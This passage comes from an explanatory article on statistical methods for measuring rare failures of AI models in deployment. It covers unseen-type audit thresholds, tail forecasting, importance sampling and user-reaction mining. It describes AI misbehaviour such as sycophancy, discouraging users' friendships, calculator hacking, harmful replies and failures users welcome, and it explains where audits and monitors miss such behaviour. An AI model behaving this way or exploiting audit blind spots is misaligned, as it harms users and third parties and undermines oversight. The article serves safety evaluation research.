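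The match is weak evidence for that, because the figure depends on how finely a researcher divides the states. In one of the sensor data sets, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity increased the number of states from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass. The 95% sensor figure also comes from an especially fine division. With broader categories, the same data would have looked much better covered.

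The reported results don't use the Good–Turing estimate either. Pal and colleagues calculated them from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero. The blind-spot mass at *τ* = 1 is therefore always zero, however much the sample missed. For the 200 conversations at *τ* = 3, this method would give 0.06 instead of 0.09.

The paper's most useful idea for social conversations is to weight each state by how serious a failure there would be. In an illustration with the sensor data, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2. A researcher could similarly give a high weight to conversations with people who have no one else to confide in, and might then find that she has read only two of them. She has to list the states in advance, so she can't assign a weight to a type of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

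### Checking repeatedly and then stopping

A reader who recalculates *f*₁/*n* after every conversation and stops as soon as it falls below some target will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that avoids this problem. With 95% probability, the true missing mass stays at or below the bound throughout testing, so the reader can check it as often as she likes.

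The method tests every candidate value *u* for the missing mass by imagining a gambler who bets that the true value is lower. Each test session multiplies her money by 1 + *λu* if it shows no new kind of failure and by 1 − *λ*(1 − *u*) if it shows one, where *λ* sets the size of the bet. If the missing mass is at least *u*, the game is fair or unfavourable to her, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. The method rules out *u* if she succeeds. It also averages over gamblers who start at different times, because one who bets from the first session loses heavily while new kinds of failure are still frequent.

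Li and colleagues tried this on records of AI agents helping programmers, in which a language model had identified failures and clustering had sorted them into 538 categories. The probability that a session would show an unseen category of failure was about 15% at the start. Certifying that this probability had dropped below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. That is a lot of testing for a rather weak guarantee, though a coarser list of categories would have needed fewer sessions.

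Imperfect graders increase the number of sessions needed. One version of the method uses a cheap grader for most sessions and checks a random portion of its labels against the truth. It reached the same 10% threshold with 896 accurate labels, compared with 3,045 when every label was accurate. However, it needed 8,943 sessions. This is a good trade for transcripts, which are easy to collect but take a lot of work to read carefully.

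The guarantee covers the total probability of unseen failures but not how harmful they are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rare failure could still do great damage, and that sampling can't bound expected harm if a single event could be arbitrarily harmful.

### OpenAI's rule for new types of misbehaviour

Serious misbehaviour in a widely used chatbot matters at prevalences far below the 10% threshold. In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues wanted to test whether GPT-5.4's real traffic contained any new type of misalignment, however uncommon. They therefore set a separate limit for each type and calculated a detection threshold, the lowest prevalence at which their sample and audit would very probably have revealed a type.

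The audit was designed to find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, with at most a 5% chance of missing any type above that threshold, on the assumption that there would be at most ten new types.

The calculation begins with one type of prevalence *θ*. In a sample of *N* independent replies, the number of cases has a binomial distribution, and the audit may miss the type if there are nine or fewer. With ten possible types, the researchers allow each a tenth of the total error, or 0.5%:

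Pr[Binomial(*N*, *θ*) ≤ 9] ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

Dividing the error this way relies on the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If each of ten types has a 0.5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is at most 5%, whether or not the types tend to occur together.

For rare behaviour, the binomial distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with mean *Nθ*. A Poisson variable has a 0.5% chance of being nine or less when its mean is 20.0. The condition is therefore *Nθ* ≈ 20, or

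*N* ≈ 20/*θ*

With about 700,000 sampled replies, the study's detection threshold *θ* is 20/700,000, which is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. A threshold of 0.01% would take 200,000 replies, and one of 0.1% would take 20,000.

Finding a single named behaviour takes only 3/*θ* conversations under the rule of three. The table shows where the difference comes from, with a total error of 5% in every row.

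| New types allowed for | Cases the audit needs | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/*θ* |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3/*θ* |
| 1 | 10 | 15.7/*θ* |
| 10 | 10 | 20/*θ* |
| 100 | 10 | 23.7/*θ* |

Most of the additional data is needed because the audit takes ten cases to detect a type. A person who reads 200 conversations and recognises every type at first sight could rule out up to ten new types that each occur in about 2.6% or more of conversations. If she needs ten cases to recognise a type, that figure rises to about 10%.

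After setting the rule, the researchers used the audit to search the real conversations for types that fitted none of their 20 categories. If a type had passed a separate review, they would have written a grader for it and counted its cases in the whole sample. If they had counted ten or more cases of any one type, they could not have claimed that no new type was above the threshold. The audit found no new types, so they could make that claim under the rule's assumptions.

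### How far to trust the threshold

The limit of ten new types, which looks like the most arbitrary assumption, has little effect on the threshold. Allowing for a hundred types would raise it only from 0.00286% to 0.0034%. The limit has more effect on the total share of replies that undetected types could make up. Just below their respective thresholds, ten types would together account for 0.03% of replies and a hundred would account for 0.34%.

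How finely the reviewers divide behaviour has a larger effect. Suppose the sample contained 40 replies in which the model discouraged users from seeing other people. Counted as one type, they would be well above the minimum of ten cases. If the reviewers split them into five types, for friends, partners, parents, siblings and colleagues, with eight cases each, no type would reach the minimum.

The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. This is probably a minor problem here, because a random sample of 700,000 replies from such heavy traffic is unlikely to include many from the same person. It could be serious in a smaller deployment. If each affected user contributed five cases to the sample, ten cases would come from only two people, and the threshold for the same sample size would rise to about 0.0053%.

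The most important assumption is that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it never misses a type with ten or more cases. If it detected only a random half of the cases and needed to detect ten, the threshold would double. But an automated audit is more likely to fail systematically. If it always classifies flattering agreement as kindness, it will miss that type of behaviour however large the sample is.

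Suppose there is a 20% chance that the audit can't recognise a particular new type at all. The total chance of missing that type is then at least 20%, however large the sample is, so the 5% in the calculation understates the risk.

The audit's one success so far, detecting calculator hacking, is little evidence that it would detect a type of behaviour with only ten cases. At the rate later measured for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 246 cases of calculator hacking.

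Researchers could test an audit's recall by planting ten examples each of many unfamiliar behaviours in the sample and checking which ones the audit reports. It would have to find all of 59 planted types to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 95% of such types. This result would extend to natural behaviours only if the planted ones were about as hard to recognise, which is difficult to arrange for behaviour nobody has yet seen.

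A threshold for all traffic is also much less sensitive to behaviour that occurs only in social conversations. If relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of the sample, as they did of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, only about 13,300 of the 700,000 replies concern them. A behaviour confined to those replies would reach the threshold only if it occurred in at least 0.15% of them, or about one in 665. The invented assistant discourages contact with a friend in 0.1% of its social conversations. If it did so in the same share of its social replies, the audit could miss the behaviour even with perfect recall.

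## Studying behaviour too rare for random sampling

A researcher who can't collect 700,000 replies, or who worries about behaviour rarer than one reply in 35,000, needs an alternative to random sampling. She can extrapolate from contexts that come close to producing the behaviour, or she can make the behaviour artificially common and correct the count with weights. Both methods estimate the rate of a behaviour she has already named, but they rely on assumptions her data can't fully confirm. She can also search for failures deliberately, which may reveal behaviour she hadn't thought of but doesn't show how often it occurs.

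### Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities

One good reply doesn't show that a context is safe. If a lonely user's message has a 1% chance of making the assistant discourage contact with a friend, 99 replies in 100 will look fine on average. This elicitation probability helps show how risky the context is, even when any one reply is unlikely to fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. Their main method has five steps:

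1. Draw *m* contexts and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*(*ψ*), the share of contexts that score at least as high. For the top score this is 1/*m*.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line. Among *n* contexts, the highest score should be roughly where *S* equals 1/*n*, which is at *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back gives *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

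The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which ln *S* is approximately linear in the tail.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 contexts and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast.

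| Number of contexts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Every tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies −ln *p* by three quarters. The forecast is sensitive to the few contexts behind it. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.2%, the forecast for 100,000 contexts would be 5.9% instead of 2.1%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, though ten is still a small number.

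Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* contexts, as in the table.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of contexts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of *n* contexts produces the behaviour when the model replies once to each. It equals 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where Π stands for the product over all the contexts.

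The prevalence is the average elicitation probability, which differs from all of these. If 0.2% of contexts have an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest have a probability of zero, the behaviour frequency is 0.2% for any threshold below 50%, while the prevalence is 0.1%. The aggregate risk can be high even when each context's risk is low. With 100,000 contexts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

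### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

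The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The baseline for the Gumbel method was a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary contexts largely determine the shape of the tail. The log-normal fit's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel method and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the log-normal fit.

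Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute because the model computes it directly, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies repeatedly and counted any that contained a relevant keyword. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

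Another test used no hostile requests. It gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of operator instructions, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power. The average error in worst-query risk was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. This test is closer to ordinary use, but Jones and colleagues point out that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open conversation.

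All these forecasts assume that test and deployment contexts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic will usually be representative enough, but they didn't test what happens when it isn't. Even a random test sample can miss a small group, such as people with no other confidant, and a line fitted to everyone else's contexts wouldn't show how the assistant treats them.

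The forecasts also extended only to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has 100,000 times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would be extremely expensive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the model to make its tail risk easier to predict.

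Estimating the elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of replies to a single context, and the method needs hundreds of contexts. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation with importance sampling.

### Weighting a skewed sample

In importance sampling, a researcher draws replies from a proposal, which is a distribution chosen to produce failures more often than the original model does. She then corrects for the skew:

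estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if reply *x* shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The original model produces *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the proposal produces it with probability *q*(*x*), and the weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Reweighting a stratified sample by each group's share of traffic is a simple case of the same correction.

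Suppose that, in one fixed context, an assistant discourages contact with a friend in 0.1% of replies. It criticises the friend in 0.02% and presents itself as better company in 0.08%. A proposal does both 200 times as often, in 4% and 16% of replies, so each failing reply has a weight of 1/200. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal contains about 200 failures, which gives

200 × (1/200)/1,000 = 0.1%.

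Direct sampling would take about 250,000 replies to reach the same precision.

Suppose the proposal criticises the friend in 20% of replies but presents itself as better company in only 0.001%. The weights become 0.001 for criticism and 80 for presenting itself as better company. About 99% of samples of 1,000 replies contain only criticism and give an estimate near 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. This estimate looks precise because it is based on about 200 cases. Most of the remaining samples contain one reply with a weight of 80 and give an estimate of about 8%. The average over all possible samples is still 0.1%, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost no sample gives an estimate close to that. If the proposal could never present itself as better company, the average would also be too low.

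*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the original model. If a tenth of the replies come from it, no weight can exceed ten, so the worst overestimate in the example falls from about 80 times the true rate to about nine times. But a sample of 1,000 replies still has only a 9% chance of containing the missing kind of failure.

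### Failures on mathematics problems

Researchers can skew the sampling of contexts instead of replies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with school mathematics problems, which a model may answer correctly 99.9% or 99.999% of the time. With uniform sampling, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million problems.

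They used nine problem templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 problems from each. Failures turned out to be highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They found such values with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Draw problems uniformly and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. For each name or number in the template, raise the probability of the values that are common among the failures, with weights to correct for how the problems were chosen.
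3. Draw new problems from the adjusted distribution and repeat, ten rounds in all.
4. Mix the final distribution with the uniform one and use it as the proposal for importance sampling.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On every other template the reduction was less than 20-fold, usually less than 10-fold, and sometimes there was none.

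The saving of 156 also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They had the model answer each problem 16 times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template was only about 1.1, because more of the failures were due to chance and fewer to the problem itself. A user who asks about a quarrel sees only one reply, so the saving for social conversations might be small even if someone found a good set of contexts to vary.

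Real conversations pose a further difficulty because the weights require *p*(*x*), here the probability that a user brings a given context. Kim and colleagues knew *p*(*x*) because they had written the templates, but nobody knows how likely a user is to give a particular account of an argument with her sister. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this requirement as one weakness of importance sampling over inputs. Another is that, for the rarest targets, the search often finds no input that triggers the behaviour, so the estimate is zero.

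*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces a method that works without access to a model's internals, but it too needs an explicit distribution over prompts. A researcher could construct one for prompts about quarrels by varying who was involved and what happened. The resulting rate would apply to prompts from her templates, and she would still need real logs to relate it to a deployed model's users.

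### Steering a model towards failure

Keeping the context fixed avoids this difficulty, because the software can calculate how likely each version of a model was to produce a given reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by steering the original model. They calculate the average difference between its internal activations on examples with and without the behaviour, then add that difference to its activations while it writes. To keep the proposal close to the original, they can blend the two models' next-token probabilities or let the original finish the reply. They choose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

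On 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling used 10,000 replies, which would contain only one failure on average at that rate, and the comparison excluded requests for which those replies contained no failures. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for much rarer failures.

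Angell and colleagues also show that sampling one reply per request can miss harmful behaviour that appears with repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each request, 74% of requests produced at least one reply that the grader labelled harmful. Some of these could be grading errors, since even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably produce at least one false flag in 10,000 replies.

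The part of the study closest to social conversation measured sycophancy in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 questions written to invite it. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy than with invented facts because sycophancy was rarer. But Angell and colleagues chose the questions to make the behaviour measurable. They say a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing it, and they leave estimating its frequency across natural prompts to future work.

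A precise estimate for one prompt may also not apply to many other prompts. When a language model reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rewording had about 10,000 times the estimated risk of the original. Estimating how an assistant responds to people who feel abandoned by a friend would therefore require prompts that express that feeling in many different people's words.

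Angell and colleagues predict the risk of unseen requests from estimates for many wordings. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and did so fairly accurately. However, most of the original requests would have had rewordings in both sets, and the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. That task is much easier than predicting the risk from new users at a thousand times the scale.

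Longer conversations would be harder still, because a conversation's weight is the product of its replies' weights. Ten replies with a weight of 2 each give about 1,000, while ten with a weight of ½ give about 0.001, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which a simulated user writes the other side, but they tested only single replies. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude.

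### Amplifying what training suppressed

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that makes a failure rarer. For every possible next token, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability, then subtract that change, multiplied by a number *α*, from the earlier version's log-probability. Setting *α* to −1 gives the trained version, 0 gives the earlier version, and higher values make the failure common.

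They first try a range of values without labelling any replies. From how far the distribution of replies has moved, they choose a value *α*\* at which failures should be frequent but still increasing steadily. They label 1,024 replies drawn at *α*\* and use the token probabilities of the failing ones to calculate the slope *s*, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with *α*. The estimated rate at any lower value *β* is

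*P*(*β*) = *P*(*α*\*) × exp((*β* − *α*\*)*s*)

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed at *α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 11,000 for the earlier version and 1 in 55,000 for the trained one. A slope 10% lower would raise the second estimate by a factor of 2.4, because extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the slope.

In tests on 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000, the method estimated 37 to within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code that could contain a security flaw.

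Reichherzer and colleagues also computed an importance-sampling estimate from the same labelled replies, which let them observe under-coverage directly. For one programming task, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling put the failure rate at about 1% of its true value, while extrapolation overestimated it by only 31%. When the amplified failures covered nearly all the real ones, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and extrapolation once overestimated the rate fivefold.

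A researcher can't tell in advance which of these situations she is in, because measuring coverage requires the large direct sample she was trying to avoid. A wide gap between the two estimates is a warning, but both could be wrong even if they agree.

### Whether skewed samples resemble real failures

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods for eliciting rare behaviour produce it in the forms a model would naturally use. The study drew 50 million replies to each of 20 WildChat prompts from a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) and collected the replies that showed behaviours such as swearing and repeating words. It then compared these with the cases each method generated.

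No method closely reproduced the real cases with little compute. Prompting and steering soon stopped improving. Training on real cases gave better results, but finding those cases meant sampling a great many replies. In one comparison, the real replies explained an idiom that happened to include a swear word, while the steered model produced swearing surrounded by gibberish. Methods whose cases more closely resembled the real ones also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

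Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only a language model could grade, in replies of up to 2,048 tokens. One of them, falsely claiming to have a body, occurred about once in 1,200 replies and is similar to the invented assistant's claims of personal experience. Every method did worse on these two than on the simpler behaviours, partly because small differences in token probabilities add up over a long reply. The same problem would affect most emotional conversations.

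Some other methods don't need a separate proposal. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into stages. If each of five stages is reached by one in ten replies from the stage before, the event's rate is 1 in 100,000, and it can be estimated without waiting for an event that rare.

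Staged estimates require a score that shows how close a reply is to failing. Xun and colleagues object that many behaviours either occur or don't, and that a good score has to be designed for each one. This may be less of a problem for social behaviour, since Sharma and colleagues could grade distortions as mild, moderate or severe, and an assistant can side with a user to varying degrees. But none of the studies of these methods has shown that they give accurate rates for real social conversations.

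### Finding failures through users' reactions

All of these methods need a grader that recognises the behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used ChatGPT users' reactions to find behaviour that nobody has named. Language models search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood is getting worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused this, explain what went wrong and group similar cases.

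Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful but fairly weak signal. If it occurred in a tenth of conversations, those would include only about 18% of all conversations with violations. The method can find rare failures mainly because the models can review millions of conversations without a list of what to look for.

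Some of the results would be worth adding to a codebook of social behaviour. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl he liked cry. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, a pattern not visible in any single reply. The method also reproduced differences between models that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o. This is a sensible check, but differences that many users have noticed are easier to find than rare failures.

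The number of cases in each group depends on both how often the failure occurs and how often users react badly to it, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong date in 0.1% of 100,000 conversations and flatters the user excessively in 1%. If the wrong date annoys 60% of the users who get it and the flattery annoys 2%, the search finds 60 wrong dates and 20 cases of flattery, although flattery is ten times as common.

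To correct the counts, a researcher would need to know how often users show annoyance at each type, which means also counting the cases where they showed none. It is simpler to define the new type and apply the definition to a random sample, as in deployment simulation. Even a sample with no cases gives an upper bound on the type's prevalence.

Searches that generate their own conversations have the same limitation. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in simulation. Each pattern could be a useful codebook entry, but how often a search finds it depends on where the search is directed. Jones and colleagues add that a targeted search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice and still miss common behaviour elsewhere.

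### Failures that users don't object to

Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens will tend to miss failures that users like. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user doesn't notice or react to, and adds that the user may even thank the assistant. In social conversations, these probably include some of the most important failures. For example, someone who wants to hear that her sister is to blame may be grateful when the assistant agrees. This would fit the favourable ratings that Claude's users gave to potentially disempowering conversations.

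The person harmed may also be absent from the conversation. If the assistant endorses a false accusation against a colleague, the colleague never sees the reply, and the user has no reason to complain. OpenAI's method caught the dating advice only because the user had become anxious about getting an answer from the girl. If the plan had made him happy, the search might have missed the conversation.

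Other harms appear too late to show up in the conversation. A user who loses a friend after following bad advice may not return to the same conversation, and a user who asks one question and leaves shows no reaction. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes identified problems the user seemed unable to see, but the models were reading conversations in which the user's mood had already declined.

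To find the remaining failures, researchers need to choose conversations differently. They could look for users who become increasingly certain that somebody is against them, or who mention fewer friends over the weeks, even if those users remain pleased with the assistant. They could also have a grader take the absent person's point of view when reading conversations about a quarrel.
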